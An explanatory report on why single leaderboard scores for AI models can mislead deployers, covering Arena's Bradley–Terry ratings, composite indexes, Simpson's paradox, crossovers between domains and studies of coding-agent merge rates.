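# Aggregate rankings versus per-domain reliability when choosing which AI model to trust

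## What does one leaderboard number measure?

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models, usually by a single score per model. The score may come from tests with known answers, people's votes on which of two answers they prefer, or a blend of many tests. Companies consult leaderboards when they choose a model to deploy, but they need to know how often a model will be wrong on the particular work they plan to give it.

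Suppose a company's legal department wants a model to read supplier contracts and flag the clauses that need a lawyer's attention. The department looks up the text leaderboard of Arena (2026), a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. On 22 November it ranked 427 models, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon stood first with 1,527 points, seven ahead of the next model. That row contains nothing about contracts, and what the department can infer from the score depends on how Arena calculated it. Other leaderboards calculate theirs quite differently.

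A benchmark is a set of test tasks, called items. Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong. A domain is a subject or kind of work, such as law, bug fixing or Korean text, for which a publisher reports separate results. A category is one of a benchmark's own divisions, which may not match any domain a buyer cares about. An aggregate score combines results from several domains or benchmarks into one number.

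In this report, a deployer trusts a model when they know how often it makes serious errors on a given kind of work and find that rate acceptable. Plain accuracy doesn't measure this because it counts all mistakes equally. When a model reviews a contract, flagging a harmless clause wastes two minutes of a lawyer's time, while missing a clause that exposes the company to unlimited liability could lose more money than the software ever saves.

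### Averages of accuracy

The simplest overall number is an average, and there are two common ways to take it. A pooled average counts all items together, so categories with more items weigh more. An equal-weight average is the mean of the accuracies in each category, regardless of category size. In the invented example below, two models answer the same 1,000 items.

| | Items | Model A | Model B |
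|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 800 | 90% | 80% |
| Contracts | 100 | 60% | 82% |
| Korean text | 100 | 66% | 75% |
| **Pooled average** | 1,000 | **84.6%** | **79.7%** |
| **Equal-weight average** | | **72.0%** | **79.0%** |

Model A gets 720 coding items, 60 contract items and 66 Korean items right, which is 846 out of 1,000. Its equal-weight average across the three domains is (90 + 60 + 66) / 3, or 72%. Model A therefore wins on the pooled average and Model B on the equal-weight average, even though both averages use the same graded answers.

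Both averages are weighted sums of the category accuracies, with weights that add up to one. Pooling weights each category by its share of the items (0.8 for coding here), and equal weighting gives each category one third. The legal department could use its own weights. If nine tenths of its documents are contracts and one tenth are Korean texts, Model A would score 60.6% and Model B 81.3%, so Model A would make about twice as many errors. The department needs this average, and can calculate it only if the publisher reports the accuracy in each category as well as the total.

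### Ratings from votes

Arena rates models by visitors' votes, without an answer key. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models respond, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo system for ranking chess players.

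Why not simply publish each model's share of wins? *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Arena's rankings, points out that raw win rates ignore the strength of the opponents: a model that mostly meets weak rivals looks better than it is. The Bradley–Terry method gives every model one hidden strength and finds the set of strengths under which the actual votes would have been most probable. Elo instead adjusts ratings one contest at a time. Both rest on the same formula. On the customary Elo scale, which Arena's numbers follow, if model A has rating *a* and model B has rating *b*, then

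P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

For a 50-point lead, the exponent is −50/400, or −0.125. Ten to that power is about 0.75, and 1/(1 + 0.75) is about 0.57, so a model with that lead should win about 57% of its contests against the other. On the November list, Gemini 4 Carbon led GLM-5.3-Flash, a much cheaper model, by 51 points, which also gives an expected win rate of about 57%. The seven-point gap between first and second place gives the leader an expected win rate of about 51%.

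The 57% includes ties, which Arena counts as half a win for each side. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose et al., 2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 and found that 35% of votes between unrelated models were ties. At that rate, a 57% score corresponds to roughly 40 wins, 35 ties and 25 losses in every 100 contests.

The same formula assumes that two models' ratings alone determine how likely one is to beat the other, even if the two have never met. Bakshi and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it is less accurate for closely related models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Correcting for the effect barely changed the leaderboard's order, so it is no reason to discard the ranking. But it matters when deciding whether to replace one version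 of a model with the next, because the ratings tend to understate how often the stronger version wins.

A more basic limit for the legal department is that a rating is purely relative. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published in 2025 under the site's earlier name, explains that only differences between scores carry information. The analysts set the scale by fixing one older model at 1,114 points, and adding 500 points to every model would not change any prediction. A rating of 1,527 therefore cannot be turned into an error rate. Two models could be 50 points apart whether both rarely misread a contract or both misread every third one. A vote also records which answer a visitor preferred, and a visitor who has not read the contract may well prefer a confident, well-organised answer that gets a clause wrong.

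The ratings also depend on what visitors ask. In the 2025 data, about 26% of new prompts involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics. The mix also changes over time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into contests, and these chats leaned towards coding and towards longer, harder requests. By November, software and IT prompts accounted for about 3.1 million of the 9.2 million votes. On Arena's (2026) separate list for those prompts, the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and GLM-5.3-Flash was 33 points, which implies a 55% win chance, compared with 57% on the overall list.

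Arena also ranks models by occupation, which is closer to what the department wants, though perhaps not as close as the label suggests. Gu, Jeong and colleagues studied more than 580,000 prompts and 100,000 side-by-side comparisons from Scale AI's Showdown platform in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*. They found that profession shapes both what people ask and which models they prefer, and that legal professionals use models heavily for drafting and refining text. A ranking built on such requests would mostly reflect writing, while contract review is mostly reading.

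### Composite indexes

A composite index combines several benchmarks, which may score models in quite different ways, into one total. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is one aggregate of this general kind. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a firm that tests models independently, is another, and its recipe is public. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these parts for version 5.0.1, current since November 2026:

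| Category (25% each) | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Items | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce files for multi-week business projects | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows across business apps | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer from long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source code well enough to merge | 132 | 15% |
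| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Finish computing tasks at a command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out research workflows at a command line | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (Hard Subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts in 42 topics without guessing wrongly | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level exam questions | 1,000 | 10% |

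AA-Omniscience contributes accuracy, with a weight of 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate, with a weight of 5%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct. A model that answers 50 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and says it does not know the other 30, has a hallucination rate of 20/50, or 40%.

The weights make a large difference to how much each test contributes. If Artificial Analysis had pooled all the items and counted each once, AA-Omniscience alone would have supplied 58% of the total, and the 40 physics problems would have supplied less than 1% instead of 10%.

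To compute the total, the firm puts each result on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the products. Most results are success rates of some sort, but they differ in strictness. An attempt at a GDP.pdf task counts only if it meets all of the task's criteria (about 13 on average). FrontierCode gives partial credit unless a code change fails a check that would block a merge. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from it and divides the result by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5 and adds 7.5 points to a total out of 100.

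The items are also not a random sample of anyone's work. For the physics part, Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 of 70 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. This is sensible if the aim is to separate strong models, because problems they all solve don't help distinguish them. It also means that a low score on the remaining 40 partly reflects the choice of problems.

An overall score of 26 therefore does not mean that a model gets 26% of anything right. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model profiles, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 overall, based on 40.6 in Knowledge Work, 18.9 in Coding, 13.0 in Science and 31.7 in General. A buyer choosing a model for office work would see the same overall score as one choosing a model for laboratory work.

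The part closest to the legal department's work is GDP.pdf, which uses long professional documents and carries 5% of the weight. A model that improved there by 20 percentage points would gain one point overall, the same as it would gain from improving by just under seven points on FrontierCode. GDP.pdf carried 10% of the weight until October 2026, when version 5.0 halved it and removed four other evaluations, so totals could shift without any change in the models.

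Artificial Analysis calls the Index the most useful single comparison in existence, but says it "may not apply directly to every use case". Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes a Legal Index that partly addresses the legal department's problem. This index leaves out the coding and science tests and reweights the rest: 30% for legal knowledge from AA-Omniscience, 25% for AA-Briefcase, 15% each for reasoning and for avoiding hallucination, 10% for GDP.pdf and 5% for AutomationBench. It is a better match, but much of it is still general office work and exam questions. The firm also runs Harvey LAB-AA, which has models produce legal documents over 120 tasks and gives them zero on any task with a material hallucination. Neither index includes that test, so a buyer has to look it up separately.

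### Matching the number to the work

Each of these numbers correctly measures something different. The pooled average is the share of items in a particular test set that a model gets right. The equal-weight average is the model's expected accuracy on an item drawn at random from a randomly chosen category. Arena's rating predicts how often its visitors would prefer one model's answer to another's on the requests they submit. The Intelligence Index is a model's score when coding, science, knowledge work and general questions each count for a quarter. The legal department needs to know in how many of the next thousand contracts the model will miss something expensive. An overall score helps with that only to the extent that performance on the leaderboard's mix of tasks correlates with performance on contracts.

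Three more terms concern using a model that is sometimes wrong. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. When a well-calibrated model states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Abstention means declining to answer or stating that the answer is unknown. In contract review, the clause could then go to a lawyer. Routing means choosing which of several models handles each task. The department might use one model for contracts and another for code.

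## Can a model lead in every category and still rank lower overall?

It can, if the two models did different work. Suppose the legal department tries two models for a month and gives each 1,000 contracts. The lawyers have heard that Model A is stronger, so they send it most of the difficult contracts and send Model B mostly routine ones. At the end of the month, they count the contracts in which each model flagged every clause that mattered.

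| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine contracts | 98 of 100 (98%) | 855 of 900 (95%) |
| Hard contracts | 720 of 900 (80%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| **All contracts** | **818 of 1,000 (81.8%)** | **925 of 1,000 (92.5%)** |

Model A did better than Model B on both routine and hard contracts, but its total is almost 11 points lower because the two models were given different mixes of contracts. A manager who reads only the bottom row will pick the worse model. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

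Each total is a weighted average of the two category rates, and Model A's is lower because hard contracts make up nine tenths of it but only one tenth of Model B's. If both models had received half routine and half hard contracts and kept their rates, Model A would have scored 89% and Model B 82.5%. Any shared mix favours Model A. If a share *h* of the contracts is hard, A scores 98 − 18*h* and B scores 95 − 25*h*, so A leads by 3 + 7*h* points, which is always between 3 and 10.

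The department can also split the misleading gap into a part due to performance and a part due to the mix. Write *a* and *b* for the two models' rates in a category, and *u* and *v* for the shares of their work that fall in it. Then, summing over the categories,

A's total − B's total = Σ *u*(*a* − *b*) + Σ (*u* − *v*)*b*.

The performance part, Σ *u*(*a* − *b*), is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 10, or 9.3 points in A's favour on the mix of work it received. The mix part is −0.8 × 95 + 0.8 × 70, or −20 points, because A received more of its work from the lower-scoring category. Together they give the observed difference of −10.7 points.

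### Patients, students and causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) traces the effect to papers by Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903, though it takes its name from Edward Simpson's short 1951 paper. In Simpson's example of 52 patients, 20 of the 40 treated patients recovered, as did 6 of the 12 untreated patients, so both groups had a 50% recovery rate. But treatment was associated with higher recovery rates among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). The overall rates were equal because women recovered less often than men with or without the treatment, and they made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones.

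In Simpson's figures, the advantage disappears in the total but does not reverse. According to Pearl's *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013), Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel published the first full reversal in 1934, and Colin Blyth added the word "paradox" in 1972.

The best-known real case comes from admissions data at the University of California, Berkeley, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell used in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975) to explore how to measure discrimination. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, by Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), reports that the six largest departments together admitted 45% of the men who applied and 30% of the women. Just over half the men, but only 7% of the women, had applied to the two departments that admitted more than 60% of applicants. When Freedman and colleagues recalculated the rates as if both groups had applied to the same mix of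 departments, they got 39% for men and 43% for women.

Women had the higher admission rate in four of those six departments and men in the other two, so the example doesn't strictly fit the definition of Simpson's paradox used here. Men still had the higher rate overall because men and women applied to the departments in different proportions. A buyer should therefore consider the mix of tasks behind an overall score even when neither model leads in every category.

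Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causal reasoning, argues that the arithmetic of a complete reversal is unproblematic, and that it seems impossible because people read "treated patients recovered more often" as "treating a patient makes recovery more likely". Under that causal reading, a reversal is impossible. Pearl proves that if an action raises the chance of success in every group, and doesn't change the relative sizes of the groups, it must raise the chance of success overall.

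The department's choice of model doesn't change how many of its contracts are hard. So if Model A would do better on both routine and hard contracts, switching everything to Model A must produce more correct reviews. The 92.5% figure applies when someone pulls a file from the archive and sees that Model B reviewed it. They can be 92.5% sure that the review is right, mainly because the file is probably routine.

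### Why a shared test set rules it out

On a fixed benchmark both models answer the same items, so the mixes can't differ. Suppose the benchmark has any number of categories, with weights *w* that are never negative and add up to one. Model A's total is Σ *wa* and Model B's is Σ *wb*. The gap is therefore

Σ *wa* − Σ *wb* = Σ *w*(*a* − *b*).

If A leads in every category, every *a* − *b* is positive. No weight is negative and at least one is positive, so the weighted sum is also positive and A must lead overall. This holds for a pooled average, an equal-weight average or any weights a buyer prefers, provided both models get the same ones. The overall gap also always lies between the smallest and largest category gaps.

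Even with different mixes of categories, model B can rank above model A overall only if B's best category rate is higher than A's worst. This is because each model's overall rate lies between its worst and best category rates, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. In the contract example, A's worst rate (80%) is well below B's best (95%), so a reversal was possible.

So when researchers report a "reversal" on a fixed benchmark, they nearly always mean a crossover, in which one model wins in some categories and loses in others. The earlier example of two averages was a crossover because Model A led in coding while Model B led in contracts and Korean text. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026), which tests models that grade other models' output, uses "rank reversal" in this sense and reports reversals in 7 of 15 pairs of models. In one pair, GPT-4o scored 35.6 points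 above GPT-5.4 in English and 11.3 points below it in Spanish.

*FormInv* (2026), which tests whether models can still solve mathematics problems after rewording, also reports "ranking reversals". With one type of rewording, GPT-4o never failed and tied for first among nine models, while Claude Sonnet failed 16.7% of the time and came seventh. With another type, Sonnet came third and GPT-4o seventh. Here too, each model beat the other in at least one category, and the largest changes in rank involved the two smallest sets, of 24 and 26 items.

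In Simpson's paradox, one model leads in every category but ranks lower overall because the models were tested on different mixes of tasks. A buyer should compare them on the same mix and choose the one that leads. In a crossover, each model leads in some categories, so even after that correction the better choice depends on the buyer's work.

The proof concerns differences between averages, but the gap between two Arena-style ratings is a logarithm of odds, so the overall gap need not equal the average of the category gaps. Suppose two models each play only against the same third model, with half the votes on coding and half on writing. Model A wins 90% of its coding votes and 36% of its writing votes, and Model B wins 80% and 20%. A leads by 141 rating points in each category. Overall, A wins 63% and B wins 50%, so A still ranks higher, but its lead is only 92 points, smaller than in either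 category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this can happen with odds even in a perfectly balanced experiment.

### Where the mixes differ

The proof doesn't apply when the two models are scored on different items. This probably happens most often in a company's production log, the record of what its models did in daily use. Staff send difficult jobs to the model they trust, or try a cheap model first and pass on whatever it can't handle. Either habit gives the better model harder work and makes it look worse, and the distortion grows as staff choose more sensibly.

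Splitting the log by difficulty helps, but it accounts only for differences that the labels record. If the lawyers also send Model A the worst of the hard contracts, its 80% in that category still understates how well it does relative to Model B's 70%. It is better to run both models on the same sample of contracts, because the proof then applies again. If that is too expensive, the department can flip a coin to decide which model gets each contract. The two sets of contracts will then differ only by chance, even in features that nobody recorded.

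The mix of tasks also changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from baseball, where batters seem to strike out more often than they used to, although they have become better at hitting difficult pitches and no worse at hitting easy ones. This is because pitchers now throw difficult pitches more often. A model's logged success rate could fall for the same reason, as users learn what it can do and give it harder work.

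Leaderboard votes raise a similar problem. The Bradley–Terry method corrects for opponents' strength, but not for what the visitors asked. Suppose two models again face only one common opponent. Model A wins 55% of its coding votes and 75% of its writing votes, and Model B wins 50% and 70%. If four fifths of A's votes concern coding and four fifths of B's concern writing, A wins 59% overall and B wins 66%. Model B is then rated 52 points higher, although it is weaker in both categories.

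Random matching gives models a similar mix of prompts if they collect votes over the same period. The mixes can differ more between models that were on the site at different times, because Arena's mix of prompts changes, as it did in May 2026.

Category rankings based on raw win rates have another weakness, because a model's opponents may also differ between categories. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) ranked models by raw win rate within categories of LMArena prompts. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, yet three of them reached the top five in one category. This large change is probably a crossover, but differences in opponents could explain part of it.

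The paradox can still occur on a fixed benchmark if the score counts only the questions a model attempted. Suppose the benchmark has 500 easy and 500 hard questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 460 easy ones (92%) and 250 hard ones (50%) right. Model B answers every easy question and gets 450 right (90%), but attempts only 50 hard ones and gets 20 right (40%). A leads in both categories, but its overall score on attempted questions is 71%, while B's is 85.5% (470 out of 550). B ranks higher because it skipped 90% of the hard questions, so its score comes mostly from easy ones.

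A answered 71% of all 1,000 questions correctly, and B answered 47%. B gave 80 wrong answers and A gave 290, so a cautious buyer might still prefer B, but that is a judgement about how much wrong answers matter. Like accuracy on attempted questions, the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience has a denominator that differs from model to model, so one model could have the lower rate in every topic and the higher rate overall.

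### Two studies of coding agents

Some of the best public data on AI at work comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that its maintainers either merge or turn down. The AIDev dataset collects pull requests written by coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own. Two 2026 studies used the 33,596 in AIDev that were submitted to projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts them. The data ends in August 2025, so the merge rates describe agents that have since been replaced, but they are still useful for showing how the mix of tasks affects a comparison.

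In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) report that maintainers merged 77.9% of pull requests overall from OpenAI's Codex and 61.6% of those from Devin, an agent made by Cognition AI. Devin led on test-writing tasks by 64.7% to 59.6%, but that lead could easily be chance. The researchers compared pairs of agents within task types 64 times, and only 6 differences remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Five of these were for bug fixes, one was for new features, and none were for tests.

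The evidence on bug fixes is much stronger. Codex had 83.0% of its fixes merged, Cursor 80.4% and Devin 45.6%. (The paper's abstract names Cursor as the leader on fixes, but the detailed results put Codex first.)

*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) applies far fewer filters to the same data. It reports merge rates by task type and the equal-weight average of those rates. Weighting each rate by its number of pull requests instead gives the pooled rates.

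| Agent | Pinna and colleagues: requests | Merged | Rahman and colleagues: requests | Equal-weight average | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2,002 | 77.9% | 21,787 | 83% | 82.8% |
| Cursor | 569 | 74.5% | 1,532 | 67% | 65.1% |
| Claude Code | 139 | 71.9% | 459 | 66% | 59.0% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,194 | 68.0% | 4,953 | 45% | 43.0% |
| Devin | 2,252 | 61.6% | 4,818 | 55% | 53.7% |

Cursor leads Claude Code by one point on the equal-weight average and by about six on the pooled rate. Very small categories raise Claude Code's equal-weight average considerably, such as 88% on 8 build tasks and 80% on 5 tasks in continuous integration (the automatic checking of new code). Features and fixes make up four fifths of Claude Code's pull requests, and maintainers merged 57% of each. With Claude Code's mix of tasks, Cursor's pooled rate would be 63.9%. So about five of the six points come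 from Cursor's higher merge rates on the same mix of work, and about one comes from the difference in mix.

The Rahman and colleagues data show no case of Simpson's paradox. In four of the ten possible pairs of agents, one agent has the higher rate in every task type where both have data, and that agent also leads overall. No mix of these tasks could have put Copilot ahead of Codex, because Codex's worst rate (68%, on performance improvements) is higher than Copilot's best (63%, on continuous integration).

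The studies' filters made a bigger difference than the mix of tasks. Rahman and colleagues removed only 47 pull requests, all of rare types, and divided the number merged by the number submitted, so a pull request that was still open lowered its agent's merge rate. Pinna and colleagues kept a pull request only if it was closed, its project had a permissive licence, and someone other than its creator had reviewed it or commented on it. That left 7,156 pull requests, including 47% of Devin's and 44% of Copilot's but only 9% of Codex's.

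The stricter filters raised every agent's merge rate except Codex's, which fell by five points. Dropping open requests can only raise a merge rate, so the other conditions must have caused the fall. The most likely reason is that requiring a comment removed many Codex requests that maintainers had merged without one. Rahman and colleagues found that 98.2% of Codex requests drew no review comments.

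The filters also changed how the agents ranked. Copilot leads Devin by 6 points in the stricter data but trails it by 11 in the broader data. Devin also loses its advantage on test tasks in the broader data, where Codex's rate is 84% on 2,029 tasks and Devin's is 50% on 117. When Pinna and colleagues restricted their data to the 11 weeks in which all five agents were active, Devin's rate rose to 68.0%, level with Copilot's. Neither study adjusts for differences between projects, although some maintainers merge nearly everything and others are strict. A buyer who ranks the agents by Copilot's 68.0% and Devin's 61.6% is therefore also comparing dates, projects and reviewers.

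### Masking, and the search for a true reversal

An average can rise while one of its categories falls. This is called masking, and people often mistake it for Simpson's paradox. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small language models to show less gender bias and then tested them for other kinds of bias. Half the questions in their benchmark are ambiguous because the text doesn't say which of two people did something, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The other half include that information.

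Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions about physical appearance rose from 62.8% to 65.7% after the training. Its accuracy fell from 57.6% to 43.3% on the ambiguous half of the questions and rose from 68.0% to 88.2% on the other half. The retrained model was more likely to name a person, whether or not the text justified it. Paraschou and colleagues link their findings to Simpson's paradox, but a true reversal would require accuracy to fall on both halves while the total rose, which could hardly happen with 788 questions in each half both before and after the training.

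The result is serious even though it was given the wrong name. A deployer who saw only the three-point gain would miss a 14-point loss on the questions where the model should hold back. But deployers can correct for masking by reading the category scores, without any reweighting.

A single search of research papers posted since June 2025 found no documented case in which one AI model beat another in every category but scored lower overall, though such cases may well exist. Simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest that full reversals occur in fewer than 3% of randomly generated tables. However, companies don't assign work randomly. This kind of reversal is a known hazard in their logs, but the logs where it is most likely are mostly private.

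### When splitting the data misleads

The category figures aren't always the ones to trust. As Pearl recounts, Simpson's 1951 paper also contained an example with playing cards in which the combined table gives the sensible answer. You can't tell which table to use from the numbers alone, because the same numbers can come from different causes.

Pearl's rule for a single category variable requires that the choice being studied not affect the category, and that the category account for every outside influence linking the choice to the result. The difficulty of a contract meets the first condition because it was there before any model read the text. It meets the second if difficulty is the only thing that both guided the lawyers' choice of model and affects the result. If the lawyers also considered the client, for example, and some clients' contracts are harder to review, neither the total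 nor the split by difficulty is reliable.

Comparing models by category can mislead when the category depends partly on what the model did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with the SAT, an American college admission test. Between 1992 and 2002, the average verbal score rose from 501 to 516, yet it fell in every grade group, from A+ students down. Schools had begun to give higher grades, so the best B students became A− students. This lowered the average of both the group they left and the group they joined, which could happen without any student doing worse.

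An AI model can produce the same pattern if the department sorts its answers by how sure the model says it is. Suppose an old version and a new version each answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 570 of 600 (95%) | 736 of 800 (92%) |
| "Unsure" | 200 of 400 (50%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| **All answers** | **770 of 1,000 (77.0%)** | **826 of 1,000 (82.6%)** |

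The new version looks worse in both rows but is better overall. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the model's own behavior determined which row each answer went in, so the weights differ. Here the total is the right guide to which version answers more questions correctly. Splitting the data by answer length, by the number of corrections a lawyer made or by whether the model asked for help would be risky for the same reason. Keeping only the pull requests that drew a comment would also be risky if good code tends to pass without one.

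Such figures are still useful to a lawyer who sees an answer marked "sure" and wants to know how often answers with that mark are right. For the new version, that is 92%, down from 95%. The department should use the total to choose the version, and the row for that mark to decide how far to rely on an individual answer.

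## How often does the best model change from one domain to another?

Models that do well in one domain tend to do well in others, yet the best model often changes from one domain to another. Both findings can hold because the first covers all the models on a list and the second only the few at the top. Across broad sets of models, about a quarter of pairs swap order when the domain changes. In pairs drawn from the 15 leading models of November 2026, the model that was better at coding was usually worse at law.

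### Studies that count crossovers

BenchHub combines 54 existing benchmarks, with about 839,000 items in total. Its developers label each item by subject, required skill and whether the answer depends on a local culture. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), they tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on about 33,000 of the English items. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) changed order between the Science ranking and the Art and Sports ranking. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half would have changed.

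The developers picked these two subjects as an illustration, so the pair probably differs more than most. On the other hand, a language model assigned the subject labels and got about 13% wrong in a validation test, which mixes the subjects together and makes them look more alike than they are.

In the same study, the median gap between a model's best and worst category rank is five places across subjects, three across skills and two between culture-specific and general items. Rankings seem to change most across subjects, but part of the difference arises because there are six subjects, three skills and two cultural groups. A model has more chances of an unusually good or bad rank in six lists than in two.

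BenchHub also reports results on test sets built for particular products. The set for a legal chatbot used items that combined legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form answers. On this set, the top two models from a general mix, both from Alibaba's Qwen family, swapped places. On the set for a guide to traditional Korean art, the leader stayed the same but lower rankings changed.

Rankings based on votes show a wider spread between categories. *Who Defines "Best"?* compared the rankings in 53 LMArena categories with the overall ranking, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The most unusual category was data processing and analysis, where three Claude models jumped from outside the top 20 into the top five. Its correlation with the overall ranking was 0.60, compared with 0.70 for web front ends and 0.76 for simple factual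 questions. The correlation exceeded 0.93 for home maintenance and for servers and storage. A buyer could therefore use the overall list with little loss when choosing a model for help with servers, but not for cleaning spreadsheets.

The largest jump was in mathematics, where minimax-m1 rose from 19th overall to first, with 138 wins and 30 losses. But when the researchers used two other models to check the answers, minimax-m1 came fourth for accuracy. In contests where exactly one answer was right, voters chose the right answer only 74% of the time. Some of the movement in vote rankings therefore reflects how a model explains its work, which matters less to a legal department than whether the work is correct.

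Model rankings can also change with language. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, six models graded the same software projects in eight languages. GPT-4o gave the highest marks in English, Chinese and Turkish, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the highest in the other five. The order reversed in 7 of the 15 pairs of models, and all seven reversals remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

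The language study's 47% (seven out of 15 pairs) and BenchHub's 29.5% count different things. BenchHub's figure compares two subjects, while the language study counts a pair as reversed if its order differs between any two of eight languages, which gives each pair 28 chances to reverse.

The language study also ranks judges by the marks they award. In English, GPT-4o marked the same work 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4 did, but this generosity may make it a worse judge. An earlier study of the same benchmark, *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), found low agreement between judges in every language. When the prompt was only partly translated into Hindi, the share of requirements judged satisfied fell from 42.8% to 23.2%.

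Some evidence suggests that these language effects are partly error. On a separate set of questions with known human preferences, the researchers estimated how far each judge's marks in each language departed from its usual pattern, and subtracted the difference. The judges' combined verdict then agreed with people 76.6% of the time, up from 68.7%. If the differences had all reflected real skill in particular languages, removing them should have reduced agreement. The study is good evidence that a model's behaviour depends on the language, but weaker evidence about which model a Korean or Spanish office should trust.

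Differences in subject can also distort comparisons between languages. BenchHub reports that 76% of the questions in the Korean version of MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, are about science and technology, while the English version leans towards the humanities and social sciences. A model that scores lower on the Korean version may therefore have trouble with Korean or with science and technology.

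### Uneven scores within one benchmark

A single benchmark can have the same problem when its average comes mostly from one kind of item. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose a measure of this called HARMONY, which runs from 0 to 1. A high value means that a model's average represents most of the benchmark's parts.

The calculation starts by grouping the items into *k* subdomains. The researchers group items on which a model's predicted answers follow similar patterns, though any fixed set of categories would also work. Suppose a subdomain contains a share *w* of the items, the model's accuracy there is *a*, and its pooled average is *m*. The subdomain then gets a closeness score:

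K = exp(−((*a* − *m*)/*b*)²).

This is 1 if the subdomain's accuracy equals the average, and it falls quickly towards 0 as the two move apart. The constant *b* sets how quickly. It is 1.48 times the median distance of the subdomain accuracies from their own median, with a minimum of two percentage points. Each subdomain's share of the total closeness, weighted by size, is

*p* = *w*K / Σ *w*K,

and HARMONY is the entropy of those shares, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread, divided by its largest possible value:

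HARMONY = −Σ *p* log *p* / log *k*.

The two invented models from the start of this report answered 800 coding items, 100 contract items and 100 Korean items. Model A, with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 66%, has a HARMONY of about 0.02. Its pooled average of 84.6% is close to its coding score and far from the other two. Model B, with 80%, 82% and 75%, has a HARMONY of about 0.26. Even a model with identical accuracy in all three categories would score only 0.58, because four fifths of the test is coding. That model would score 1 if the categories were equal in size.

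So a low value can come from a lopsided test, a lopsided model or both. HARMONY is also a poor guide to the size of the gaps in percentage points, because *b* grows with the spread of the accuracies. And it describes only one model at a time. If every model does worse on contracts, they could all have low HARMONY and still rank in the same order in every domain.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 36 models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. To see whether it mattered, they removed items that closely resembled others, taking more from benchmarks with low HARMONY. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but often shifted significantly on PubMedQA, which uses questions about biomedical research. A hospital that relied on the original PubMedQA average would be using a score that depended partly on how many near-duplicates the test contained.

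In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models had lower HARMONY than smaller ones, meaning their performance was less even across domains. In the Gemma and OLMo families, larger models had higher HARMONY. A buyer therefore can't assume that paying for a larger model will bring more even performance.

### Evidence for a common factor

However, new models tend to improve on nearly everything at once. Epoch AI compared how models rank on different benchmarks, which it sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. (One sentence in its methods notes swaps the two figures.) A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore helps predict its rank on a mathematics benchmark, almost as well as another mathematics benchmark would.

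This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one estimate of general capability. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks Epoch AI checked, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. The correlations are partly due to the index being calculated from those same benchmarks, but even so, at least one benchmark has a correlation of only 0.46.

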